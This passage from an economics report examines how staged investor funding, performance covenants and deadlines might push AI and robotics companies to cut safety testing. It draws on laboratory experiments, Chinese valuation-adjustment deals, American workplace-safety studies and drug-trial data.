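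### The case for paying in stages

Economists usually regard staged funding as a way to stop bad projects early. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes a milestone such as a prototype as a cheap way to learn about a project's quality before investing more. Some of the bad projects that investors stop would also have been dangerous.

This benefit could outweigh the harm in the worked example. Suppose one robot design in ten has a hidden flaw that gives it a 30% chance of causing the $2bn accident. Stopping every flawed design would avoid 10% × 30% × $2bn = $60m of expected damage per project. That is more than the $40m that staging adds, even if every company with a tranche cuts its tests. Investors would have to stop more than two thirds of the flawed designs for staging to reduce expected damage overall.

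Investors might not manage to stop a flawed project, because the tests that companies cut could be the ones that would reveal the flaw. An investor who learns of the flaw also has to be willing to abandon the project, and will probably give more weight to a possible loss on the shares than to injuries to strangers. Funding a project in stages works best for safety when the milestones require safety evidence, as with the clinical tests in some of the contracts Kaplan and Stromberg studied.

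The effect of removing the tranche depends on what replaces it. If the investor paid the $100m in advance, the company would keep the tests. But a company with no promised funding has to find new investors, and launching the product might raise its chance of finding $100m by 30 percentage points. It would then gain $35m from cutting the tests, compared with $25m under the tranche, so replacing covenants with ordinary fundraising could strengthen the incentive to cut them.

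Myers (2005) models another problem with depending on future rounds. Existing investors can use a founder's need for money to demand a better price. This discourages founders from working hard, and the resulting losses can exceed the benefits of staging. Committing in advance to bring a group of investors into later rounds reduces the problem and preserves the option to stop funding. In the worked example, such a commitment should make an early launch less necessary, provided the new investors don't require one.

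### Contract terms that protect testing

The simplest remedy is to make the tranche conditional on completing the tests. A company that cut them would then receive the money only if nobody noticed. With a 25% chance of getting caught, its chance of payment after cutting would be 60% × 75% = 45%, or 5 percentage points higher than if it had kept the tests. Those 5 points and the $5m saving are together worth $10m, which equals the expected loss from accidents. An inspector who caught more than a quarter of violations would therefore be enough to remove the incentive to cut tests, even with no further penalty. This works only for tests written into the contract.

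Waivers are more effective when they depend on testing. If the investor forgives some missed deadlines whether or not the company ran its tests, the company keeps the tests only when it expects forgiveness more than 75% of the time. If the investor forgives only companies that ran all their tests, a 25% chance is enough, because cutting the tests also forfeits the chance of a waiver. The policy can influence the decision to test only if the founder knows about it in advance.

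A fixed grace period helps some companies and harms others. With sixty extra days, a company that was a week late is more than seven weeks early and keeps its tests. But a company that was nine or ten weeks late, and had no realistic chance of payment, is now only about a week late and has a reason to cut tests. Companies may also plan around the new date from the start, in which case the extension achieves nothing.

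Pausing the deadline while tests are under way avoids this problem. Cutting the tests no longer helps the company meet the deadline, and the $5m saving alone doesn't justify the risk. But a company could abuse the pause. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studies contractors who hide their own delays by inventing setbacks or reporting real ones late. The best contract it finds combines a soft deadline with a bonus for early delivery, and sometimes cancels a project after a late setback instead of extending it. A pause for safety tests would need an outside evaluator to confirm that the tests were real. Adding an early-delivery bonus would bring back some of the pressure to skip them.

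Investors could also reduce the payment gradually as the delay grows. This removes the sudden loss at the deadline but spreads the incentive over every day of delay. If each day cost the company $1m, cutting the tests to save 15 days would be worth $15m, and the company would do it whatever its forecast. To prevent this, the daily reduction would have to stay below about $333,000. The $100m would then take at least 300 days to run out, and many investors would hardly consider that a deadline.

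Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two changes inside the company. The first is to restrict what people may do rather than pay them to act differently, for example by forbidding any release before the tests are complete. The second is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A company could give its sales staff bonuses and leave the release decision to a safety head on a fixed salary. The safety head would then have no bonus that depends on the release, but would still know that everyone will lose their jobs if the tranche doesn't arrive.

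Investors and companies might agree to such terms without pressure from regulators. In the worked example, the tranche is a transfer between them, so skipping the tests saves the two sides together $5m but costs them $10m in expected accident losses. Both could be better off with a condition that prevents it. But if the company would lose less than $250m in an accident, the two sides together gain from skipping the tests and have no financial reason to write the condition. Laws that made companies pay for more of the damage, or required the tests, would matter most for those companies.

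### Experiments on missed goals

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether people lie about missing a goal. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group was told only to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, which about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. A third had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it. The students then checked their own work. This appeared to be completely anonymous, but an extra round with unique letters let the researchers match each student's words to their claims.

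At least once, 10.5% of students without a goal overstated their results, compared with 22.7% of those with an unpaid goal and 30.2% of those with a paid one. The difference between the two goal groups was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that goals encourage lying than that money does. Most students in every group were honest. The goals also did not produce a statistically significant increase in the number of valid words, which Schweitzer and colleagues attribute partly to the one-minute limit.

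The students lied most often when they were one word short of the goal. In rounds with eight valid words, students without a goal claimed nine or more 15% of the time (4 of 27), compared with 34% for those with an unpaid goal (10 of 29) and 48% for those with a paid one (16 of 33). This fits the prediction that a covenant has most influence near the target, although the reason may differ. In the worked example, the company acts because a small change greatly improves its chance of payment. The students could have falsely claimed to meet the goal with little risk however few words they had made, so they may have found a small lie easier to excuse.

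Repeated goals seem to make cheating more common. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a later experiment in which 159 undergraduates did a series of paid tasks with high, low, rising, falling or do-your-best goals. High goals produced more cheaters, and the effect grew with each consecutive goal. Starting with a high goal also led to more cheating, even if later goals were easier. The researchers, Welsh and Ordóñez, attribute the cheating to hard goals leaving people drained and less able to control themselves, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016). A startup with a milestone every six months might see a similar effect, though its founders have time to recover between milestones.

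Researchers disagree about how much these results matter. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argue that others have overstated the benefits of goals and that the harm is systematic. According to Penn Today, supporters of goal setting object to their use of anecdotes such as news stories, and Locke and Latham, two leading researchers in the field, reply that organisations can't thrive without a focus on results. Schweitzer answers that a few bad effects could be large enough to outweigh many good ones. His argument reasonably describes accidents, which are rare and severe, but the experiments measured only small lies.

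### Experiments on the threat of termination

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested Manso's theory with 379 participants at a Harvard laboratory. In the main experiment, each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district. The best location was the school, but it required a quite different recipe, so anyone who moved there was likely to earn less at first.

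Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. By the final period, 40% of those who earned a share of profits throughout had chosen the school, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those who earned a share of profits only in the last ten periods. This last group could fail in the first ten periods without losing pay, and it made the highest average profits.

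Two further groups had the same pay scheme, but the experiment ended early if their profits in the first ten periods fell below a threshold, a condition much like a tranche. One of these groups was promised 250 francs (worth $2.50) if that happened. Among participants who met the threshold, 65% of this group finished at the school, compared with only 45% of the group without compensation. In the first ten periods, participants chose an unfamiliar location 82% of the time without the threat of early termination, 47% with it, and 59% with both the threat and the compensation.

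The result depends on where Ederer and Manso set the threshold. Participants could reach it by following the old manager's advice, so exploring put the rest of their earnings at risk for no immediate benefit. A threshold that only a new approach could reach might have encouraged exploration. This suggests that a modest sales milestone would encourage a robotics company to keep its existing design, while a milestone for a new braking system would encourage it to work on the brakes.

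The compensation resembles partial funding after a missed milestone, which would let a company finish its tests before closing or finding other investors. The compensation didn't fully remove the effect of the threat. When Ederer and Manso included the participants whose experiment had ended early, the compensation's effect on finding the best location was no longer statistically significant.

### From students to company boards

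A strength of these experiments is that the researchers assigned the goals and pay schemes at random, whereas investors may impose the harshest terms on the companies they trust least.

But the participants' decisions were very different from a board's decision to release a robot. Each student acted alone and believed nobody could trace a false claim, whereas directors decide as a group, take legal advice and leave emails that a court may later read. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that goals may not significantly increase dishonesty where people's performance is visible and others hold them to account. Boards may therefore behave better than students, but they may also behave worse, because $100m and the survival of a company are stronger temptations than $2, and a group can spread the blame.

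The misconduct observed in the laboratory did not include cutting safety work. Schweitzer and colleagues measured lying about results, but a founder can skip a test without lying to the investor. They also cite Jensen's description of companies that shipped unfinished products to meet sales goals. That behavior is closer to cutting safety work, but the evidence comes from business cases, not an experiment. Ederer and Manso's participants risked only their own earnings when they explored or played safe.

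A closer test would ask experienced managers to decide when to release a simulated product. Researchers could randomly assign some of them a tranche, vary the time left before its deadline, and make an accident costly to another participant. If the worked example is roughly right, managers should skip tests most often in the last few weeks before the deadline, and a pause for testing should remove most of the difference.

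## Company data on targets, research spending and safety

Nobody seems to have measured how a performance covenant affects safety work. Researchers have studied how covenants affect profits, accounts and research spending, mostly in China, and how other financial pressures affect injuries and product recalls, mostly in the United States. Chinese startups that sign valuation adjustment mechanisms (VAMs) appear to move money from research to sales. American companies under financial pressure have roughly 5% to 25% more injuries or safety violations, depending on the study. Together these results make it plausible that covenants reduce safety work, but this is an inference.

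### Profit promises in Chinese acquisitions

When a listed Chinese company buys a private one, the sellers often promise a certain profit for the next two or three years and agree to repay part of the price if the business falls short. The sellers usually stay on as managers, so the people who would owe the money also run the business. Buyers publish these terms, which makes them easier to study than venture contracts.

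Bi (2021), in *Make a promise*, compared 225 acquisitions that had a VAM with 798 that did not, from 2009 to 2014. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares did 5.5 percentage points better, relative to the market, if the deal had a VAM. The advantage shrank to 2.4 points once Bi allowed for differences between the buyers and deals. Among buyers with below-median profits, those that used a VAM also had a better return on assets (annual profit as a percentage of everything the company owns) in the following year. *Performance commitment in acquisitions, regulatory change and market crash risk* (2019) reports similar benefits, including a lower risk of a crash in the buyer's share price.

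Bi did not measure research spending or safety, and cutting back on testing would also raise profits at first. The deals with and without a VAM were also very different. Buyers paid entirely in cash in 38% of the deals with a VAM and 95% of those without one, and the deals with a VAM were about four times as large relative to the buyer.

The higher profits often don't last. *Over-commitment in M&A Valuation Adjustment Mechanism agreements* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,144 acquisitions from 2010 to 2019 in which the sellers promised a level of profit. In the most ambitious fifth, they promised at least three times the previous year's profit. After the promise expired, the buyer's return on assets fell by 2.9 percentage points more in this group than in the rest, a large difference given an average return of 2.4%. The paper also includes seven years of profit figures for 510 of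 the acquired companies. On average, these companies far exceeded their promise in the first year and only just met it in the next two. Their profits then fell almost to where they had started.

Chen and colleagues blame managers who sacrificed the future to meet the target, but they also suspect collusion. Sellers in the ambitious group received on average 14.5 times their company's book value. *Performance commitment in M&As and stock price crash risk* explains that, under Chinese guidance, a high valuation should rest on an equally high promise, so a seller who wants a high price has to promise a lot. *Stock Overvaluation, Commitment and Achievement of Performance* (Guan and Liu, 2021) found that sellers who promised faster growth did worse at delivering it. In some of these deals, both sides may have known that the promise was unrealistic.

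Part of the slump may also come from accounting. Zhang, Wen and Song (2020) found that buyers wrote off more goodwill (the part of the purchase price above the value of the identifiable assets) in the first year after a promise expired. A write-off lowers the buyer's reported return even if nothing has changed at the acquired business. The slump is therefore weak evidence that managers neglected anything, let alone safety.

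### Startups that signed VAMs

Evidence on venture-backed startups comes mostly from the National Equities Exchange and Quotations, where companies have to disclose their valuation adjustment mechanisms (VAMs) when they join. Huang and Geng (2026), in *Research on the Impact of Valuation Adjustment Mechanism on Corporate Innovation*, studied such companies from 2013 to 2021. After signing a VAM, the companies innovated less, spent less on research and had a smaller share of research staff, while sales spending and the share of sales staff rose. Innovation fell more at companies with weak governance or in uncertain markets.

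This is close to what the theory of unmeasured tasks predicts, since sales count towards this year's target and most research doesn't. But research is not the same as safety work. An AI company that cuts research might do less testing, or it might test its current model as thoroughly as before and delay the next one, which would leave it with fewer new products that could go wrong.

Huang and Geng also report that investors who appointed directors learned more about the company and became more tolerant of failure, which helped innovation. *The Impact of Performance Commitments Signed by Financing Firms on R&D Expenditures* (2023), a thesis from Nankai University, finds that performance commitments crowd out research but that flexible contract terms reduce this effect. Huang supervised the thesis, so it isn't fully independent support.

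Reported research spending is an unreliable measure because a company could report more research without doing more. *Does Performance Commitment Change Affect R&D Manipulation?*, which covers Chinese acquisitions from 2011 to 2022, finds that companies manipulated their research figures more after the parties changed a profit promise. The main motive was to obtain tax breaks and subsidies.

Founders under a VAM also adjust their companies' profits. He and Ge (2023), in *风险投资对赌协议对盈余管理的影响研究*, examined 822 venture-backed companies, of which 249 had a VAM that required a listing. If the company did not list in time, the founder usually had to buy back the investors' shares, mostly at a return of 10% to 20% a year. He and Ge estimated how much of each company's profit came from discretionary accounting choices, such as recording revenue early. In the year before listing, this amount averaged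 3.5% of assets at the other companies and was higher at VAM companies by about 6.9% of assets. The difference was statistically significant only for companies listing close to their deadline and for those whose investors had not appointed a director or executive.

He and Ge found no significant effect on real decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending or overproducing to lower unit costs. They suggest that founders prefer accounting adjustments because real cuts do more lasting damage. If so, a founder who can meet a target through accounting has less reason to skip tests, though accounting can't help meet a launch date. But the estimate for real decisions was larger than the one for accounting (7.9% of assets against 4.7%, with both years combined) and much less precise, so a substantial effect remains possible.

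The accounting effect was not significant in industries that China's five-year plans favoured, which He and Ge attribute to more lenient reviews by regulators. Chinese AI and robotics companies probably belong to this group. They may have less need to adjust their profits before listing, but the result does not suggest that they face less pressure to launch.

### Telling cause from selection

Investors and founders choose whether to sign a VAM, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Suppose VAMs have no effect on accidents, and half of all startups are weak and have 10 accidents a year per 1,000 workers, while the strong ones have 5. If 80% of the weak startups sign a VAM but only 20% of the strong ones do, the companies with VAMs will average 9 accidents and the others 6, so the rate will be 50% higher at companies with VAMs.

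Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Is a promise a promise?*, found this kind of selection among Chinese buyers, who were more likely to use profit promises if they were young, had low profits, paid in shares or bought a company in another industry. Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways.

| Design | What researchers compare | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and matching | Companies of similar size, debt and profit | Nobody recorded some of the differences, such as how careful the founder is |
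| Fixed effects | The same company or workplace at different times | Something else, such as the management, changed at the same time |
| Instrument | Companies that an outside influence made more or less likely to sign | The influence also affects the outcome in another way |
| Natural experiment | Companies that an outside event affected and similar ones that it didn't | The two groups were already heading in different directions |
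| Cut-off | Companies just above and just below a limit | Companies manipulate which side they are on |

He and Ge used two of these designs. They matched 204 companies with a VAM to similar ones without, and the results hardly changed. They also used an instrument, the share of recent venture deals in other cities and industries that included a VAM. This raised the estimated effect to 44–54% of assets, roughly ten times the matched result. Few companies could hide that much in their accounts, so the instrument probably reflects something besides the VAM. For example, VAMs might become more common when investors are nervous, and companies that raise money in such periods might differ in other ways.

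Bi tries to correct for hidden differences by using whether the buyer had signed a VAM with an investor before going public. This works only if the earlier VAM affects the later acquisition solely through the choice of contract. But managers who once accepted a VAM might be more ambitious, which could affect the acquisition in other ways.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

American studies measure safety directly, but they examine other kinds of target, such as analysts' profit forecasts for listed companies. Missing a forecast even slightly can be expensive, as with an all-or-nothing covenant. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) reports that eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent.

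Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, combined earnings forecasts with injury records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Among companies that met or just beat it, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending or where workers produced more. Caskey and Ozel infer that these companies spent less on training and supervision and made people work faster or longer.

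Weakness alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, because the weakest companies should be among those that missed the forecast. Strong demand doesn't explain it well either, since companies with the most orders should have beaten the forecast comfortably. But the companies were not randomly assigned to groups, and managers who often beat forecasts by a cent may also run less safe factories in years when no target is close.

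The relationship was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts. In each case, injuries are more expensive for the company. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and managers there talk about safety more often on calls with investors. The analysts who set the targets may therefore also discourage some of the harm, as the investors who appointed directors in He and Ge's sample seem to have discouraged false profits.

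### Debt, cash and pressure to produce

A covenant can also affect safety by leaving a company short of money. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) explain that the ideal test of this would give extra money at random to one of two identical companies and count the injuries at both. They approximated this test with records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009.

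Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time and found that when a company's debt rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries were related to past debt but not to present or future debt, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the borrowing. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this relationship disappeared in the comparison of each workplace with itself. A lasting difference between the companies, perhaps in how well they were managed, probably explained it.

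Cohn and Wardlaw then used three outside events that each changed the cash flow of some companies and not others: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. The results imply that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. An unrelated change could have coincided with one of these events, but is less likely to have coincided with all three. This is the best evidence that a shortage of money itself makes workplaces less safe.

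Companies with higher injury rates were also worth less, by 6.1% for each standard deviation increase in the injury rate. If injuries cause even part of that difference, some safety spending would pay for itself, yet companies short of cash seem to cut it. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest this is because the benefits arrive slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors. Both points apply at least as strongly to testing an AI model for rare failures.

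A company's finances also seem to affect its customers' safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found more frequent and more serious product recalls at companies with heavy debts or a higher risk of financial distress. Results from two natural experiments, both sudden falls in industry cash flow, support a causal interpretation. Recalls are a better comparison for AI products than workplace injuries, because a faulty product can hurt people outside the company. But recalls include only defects that someone found and acted on, so a company that can't afford to look for defects may appear safer than it is.

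*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines. Injuries and safety violations increased when metal prices rose, making each tonne more valuable. When an event raised a mine's cash flow without making its metal more valuable, injuries fell.

Performance covenants can create both kinds of pressure. A revenue target makes each sale before the deadline worth more, as a higher metal price does for a mining company, while an unpaid tranche leaves the AI company short of cash. The mining results suggest that even well-funded AI companies could neglect safety during a boom, because stopping to test would lose them so many sales.

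### Safety after a company breaks a loan covenant

In the safety studies, the closest thing to a performance covenant is a loan covenant, a borrower's promise to keep a measure such as net worth above a set level. If the borrower breaks the covenant, the lender can demand early repayment or impose harsher terms.

*Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) studied 2,049 American companies from 2000 to 2017. The federal regulator found 22% more workplace safety violations at companies in the year after they breached a debt covenant. Since the average company had 0.31 violations a year, this amounts to one extra violation for every 14 companies in breach. Chatterjee and colleagues also report an 83% increase in penalties, but their estimate of 0.144 on a logarithmic scale would ordinarily mean an increase of about 15%.

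They then looked only at companies within 20% of the limit. If a loan requires a net worth of at least $100m, a company with $99m should closely resemble one with $101m, except that the first company's lender has gained power over it. In this narrower group, the increase was 25%.

The companies on the two sides of the limit were less alike than this design requires. Those in breach averaged 0.38 violations and the others 0.16, a difference of 0.22. Controlling for size, industry and other characteristics removed about two thirds of that difference, reducing it to 0.077. The 20% band is also wide. With a limit of $100m, it would include companies with $81m and $119m. And since companies can adjust their accounts to stay above the limit, those that fall below it may be the ones that could not adjust them any further.

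Violation counts don't measure injuries directly, and they depend partly on how often inspectors visit. Cohn and Wardlaw cite an earlier study in which companies with more debt had fewer violations, and they point out that some cuts raise the risk of injury without breaking any rule. Chatterjee and colleagues partly address this problem by also examining injury rates at large workplaces in hazardous industries, and find that these rose after a breach too.

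Chatterjee and colleagues cite research in which companies that broke loan covenants spent less on research without producing less innovation, perhaps because lenders stopped wasteful projects. The increase in safety violations after a breach was statistically significant only at companies with heavy debts, no credit rating or fewer union members. A startup would usually fit at least two of those descriptions, though it may have investors instead of lenders.

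The study measures what happens after a company misses a target, so it is relevant to a robotics company that must save money after losing a tranche of funding or after its investors take control of the board. It is weaker evidence about a founder rushing to launch before a deadline.

### Applying the results to AI companies

American employers in these studies had to log injuries under common definitions, and researchers could calculate injuries per hour worked. Most AI companies publish nothing comparable. A raw count of harmful incidents would rise with the number of users even if the product became safer, and companies may define incidents differently. Research budgets don't help much, because they seldom show how much companies spent on safety.

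Even good records might not reveal an effect of this size. Suppose 100 AI companies, half of them with covenants, each had a 10% chance of a serious incident every year. Over five years, each group would have about 25 incidents. If covenants raised the risk by 12%, the companies with covenants would have three more, which could easily happen by chance. Researchers would need more than a thousand incidents in each group to detect the increase reliably. They would instead have to measure something more frequent, such as minor incidents, hours of testing or days between a product's completion and its release.

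The average increase of 12% could also come from large cuts at a few companies close to a target and none at the rest. The average is a reasonable guide to the total harm from injuries such as sprains and falls, but the few companies that cut the most matter far more when an AI system could cause a disaster.

The effect of a target might be stronger at AI software companies than in the American data. Unions, compensation costs and government contracts seem to protect factory workers, but people an AI product harms often have no union and no automatic claim to compensation. On the other hand, users can publicise a chatbot's failure within hours, while a factory injury may appear only in the company's log. The American results apply more directly to robot makers, which have their own factories and can recall a faulty machine.

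Chinese robot makers would be the best place to look for a direct effect of covenants on safety. Many have listing or profit deadlines agreed years earlier, so whether a robot is ready just before a deadline or well after it is partly luck. If covenants reduce safety work, robots released in the last few months before a deadline should have had less testing and more recalls than other robots from the same company.

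## Drug trial data on funding pressure and deadlines

The best-supported finding from drug development is that companies push weak drugs into further trials when their managers would lose a lot by stopping or would earn a bonus for continuing. There is much less evidence that investor pressure leads to poorer trials or harms patients.

Biotech is the best-documented comparison with AI because investors often pay in stages (more than a quarter of Cooley's recent life-science financings had tranches), databases record when each drug enters each phase of testing, and a regulator decides whether it can be sold. Phase 1 trials test safety in a few dozen people, Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials test this again in up to several thousand. According to industry figures cited in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni,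 2025), 52% of drugs get through Phase 1, 29% through Phase 2, 58% through Phase 3 and 91% through the regulator's review, so about 8% of the drugs that start human trials reach the market.

A company in a hurry could advance a weak drug, which wastes money and gives trial patients something unlikely to help them. It could run a worse trial, with too few patients or too short a follow-up to show whether the drug works. Or it could harm patients, during the trial or after the drug goes on sale. Evidence for one of these outcomes isn't evidence for the others, though people easily confuse them. For example, a company can test a weak drug very well, and the trial will then expose the weakness before the drug reaches the public.

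### Small companies and weak drugs

In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that listed companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with small ones, which had revenue of $30m or less and usually one or two drugs in development. They also split the small companies by cash holdings.

| | Established companies | Small companies with less than $30m in cash | Small companies with more cash |
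|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase 1 | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase 2 within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered Phase 3 within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Taken together, the small companies moved 61% of their drugs into Phase 2 within two years, but only 14% of those drugs, about one in seven, went on to Phase 3, compared with about one in three at the established companies. Tumours shrank in 6% of patients in the small companies' Phase 2 trials and in 12% of patients in the established companies' trials. By the time of the study, the regulator had approved 8.5% of the small companies' drugs that reached Phase 2 quickly and 28.6% of the established companies' drugs that did so.

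The small companies stopped fewer drugs after Phase 1, the opposite of what we would expect if they had started with worse ones. Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that the small companies were betting on riskier drugs that could earn more. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and the seven that small companies launched earned an average of $12.7m in their first year on sale, compared with $99.7m for the established companies' launches.

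Guedj and Scharfstein's own explanation is that the managers of a company with one drug can't bear to give it up. Suppose a successful Phase 2 trial would make a drug worth $200m, the trial costs $25m, and the company could sell the untested drug for $5m. Shareholders should want the trial if

chance of success × $200m − $25m ≥ $5m

which requires a chance of at least 15%. If keeping the company going is worth another $10m to its managers, they will run the trial at any chance above 10%. A company with only $2m in cash would have to raise the other $23m, and new investors would pay only if the chance were at least 11.5%. A company with $30m in the bank doesn't have to ask anyone.

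This makes the study hard to use as evidence against performance covenants. The companies with the most money advanced the weakest drugs, and a shortage of cash seems to have restrained the rest. An investor who holds back a tranche until the Phase 1 results are in should restrain companies in a similar way, provided the milestone requires good results and not just the start of the next trial. But the cash-rich group contained only 41 drugs, and companies may have raised the cash because they already planned a Phase 2 trial. Phase 1 results also did little to predict which drugs went forward, so managers may have had little evidence on which to base their decisions.

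The study left out 65 drugs from private companies, many of which probably had venture funding. Guedj and Scharfstein thought that providing this funding in stages might stop work on weak drugs, but that investors who wanted to take a company public might push a drug into a later phase to make the company easier to list.

### Bonuses for moving drugs forward

The closest thing to a milestone payment in the trial data is a bonus that large drug companies pay their managers. Da Rin and colleagues collected the pay rules of 42 companies and the results of 3,802 drug projects between 2006 and 2020. The share of companies that tied part of executives' variable pay to research goals, such as the number of drugs that moved to the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. These goals determined about a quarter of variable pay on average.

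Da Rin and colleagues compared drugs that a company had invented with drugs it had licensed, on the theory that managers scrutinise a licensed drug more closely because it costs more. Licensed drugs in Phase 2 were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to advance to Phase 3. Most of that gap came from companies with the bonuses, and annual bonuses mattered more than long-term share awards. The gap showed no clear trend before a company introduced the bonuses and widened afterwards. Companies also kept more of their own drugs in development, about one more after four years and two more after nine, when the typical company had six.

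A drug counted as a success in this study if it entered the next phase, which is also what the bonus rewards. A bonus could therefore raise the success rate without improving any drug, and Da Rin and colleagues concede that this may explain why the companies' own drugs did somewhat better in Phase 1. The Phase 2 result is more convincing because fewer drugs advanced even though managers earned money for advancing them.

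Some companies reached the same conclusion about themselves. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." AstraZeneca reviewed 28 projects that had failed in Phase 2 because the drug didn't work, and judged that five had entered the phase on weak clinical evidence. It suggested that yearly targets for the number of projects had encouraged teams to advance them.

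These bonuses come from employers, not investors, so they resemble Elon Musk's award at Tesla more than a tranche. A tranche is usually worth far more to a startup than a bonus is to an executive at a large drug company. If a quarter of variable pay can change which drugs go forward, a payment the company needs to survive plausibly could too.

### Milestone contracts and venture investors

Evidence from actual milestone contracts is less clear. When a large company licenses a drug, it usually pays the inventor each time the drug enters a new phase. The large company also decides whether the drug advances, so it has to pay if it chooses to continue. In a venture tranche, the startup both makes the decision and receives the money. Data on licensed drugs can show how contracts affect whether companies keep developing a drug, but they are a poor guide to how a founder behaves when a tranche is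 at stake.

Studies disagree on whether licensed drugs are more likely to succeed. Guedj, in *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, examined 4,057 drugs at 40 large companies from 1984 to 2001, including 447 developed under contract with a smaller partner. Companies were more likely to continue the contracted drugs, but those drugs were less likely to succeed. Guedj attributes this to rigid contracts that made it hard to stop development. Da Rin and colleagues also find that companies were less likely to drop licensed drugs for business reasons, but in their later data licensed drugs succeeded more often. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) had already described the evidence as mixed.

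Robinson and Stuart (2002), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, studied 126 contracts from the 1990s under which a larger company, usually a drug maker, paid a small biotech company for genetics research. Every contract tied staged payments to research milestones. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, bought another $5m of shares in Cadus when Cadus reached a milestone. All but two of the deals covered work done before human trials, and the study contains no data on trial results or safety.

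The biotech contracts that Robinson and Stuart studied are useful for thinking about AI because they covered staffing as well as results. In 57 of them, the biotech company had to keep a set number of full-time staff on the project. Twelve required staff with particular qualifications, and sixteen named the people who had to work on it. An investor in a robotics company could likewise require ten named engineers to stay on collision testing until the launch, which would stop the founder from moving them to a sales demonstration. But Robinson and Stuart gathered from people in the industry that nobody had a formal way to check whether such promises were kept.

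The largest study of venture-backed drug companies, *How Does VC Specialization Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tracked the projects of about 1,400 American startups from 2000 to 2020. Venture funds with few companies in their portfolios were more likely to take board seats, and their startups' drugs moved more slowly through trials. In any quarter, a project had about a 1.4% chance of entering the next phase. When the startup's investors had portfolios one standard deviation larger, that chance was higher by 0.45 percentage points, or about a third.

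Li and colleagues argue that hands-on investors make startups shelve projects that will take too long. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its backers' money, while a drug can need more than eight years of trials. The effect appeared only in early projects and in diseases where trials take longest. Among projects that startups abandoned, those with specialised investors were more likely to have been dropped in favour of another project in the same company.

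In 2014 Acerta Pharma was preparing to take a cancer drug into Phase 2. Its founding chief executive wanted to keep testing the drug against the most common adult leukaemia, which would require comparing it with a rival drug over many years. The lead investor preferred a rare lymphoma that qualified for faster approval, and the company replaced the chief executive. The regulator approved the drug for the lymphoma in 2017 and gave it full approval for the leukaemia in 2019. By 2023 the drug's annual sales had reached $2.5bn.

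The investor's deadline changed what the company tested first, but nothing in the account suggests that the company tested the drug carelessly. A similar deadline from an AI investor might lead a company to favor a chatbot it can sell this year over a robot that needs five years of trials. That choice could be good or bad for safety.

Larger funds may attract better startups, so Li and colleagues also used an instrumental variable. When public pension funds adopted environmental investment goals, some of the venture funds they backed had to diversify, and drug projects at those funds' startups then moved faster. This supports a causal interpretation if the new goals had no other effect on the startups. The study measures portfolio size but not contract terms, and no published study seems to compare drug trials at startups with and without milestone tranches.

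### Whether the trials themselves got worse

None of these studies measures how well companies ran their trials. A study that did would compare the number of patients, the length of follow-up, the use of control groups and how often companies changed a trial's goals partway through. The low tumour response at small companies probably reflects weaker drugs. It could also reflect sicker patients, although Guedj and Scharfstein found that about the same share of patients in both groups of companies had already received other treatments.

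Pfizer's review of its own failures comes closer. Da Rin and colleagues quote its finding that many programmes never gathered good evidence that the drug was acting on its target in the body. When such a drug failed in Phase 2, the team couldn't tell whether the drug was too weak or the target was wrong. That is a failure of testing, and AstraZeneca's five projects with weak evidence may be another example. Neither company linked the problem to its investors.

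### Review deadlines and harm to patients

The best-known evidence of harm to patients concerns the regulator's deadlines, which investors do not set. Since a 1992 law, the FDA has had a target date for each new drug application, 10 months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Because withdrawals are rare, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to almost 28.

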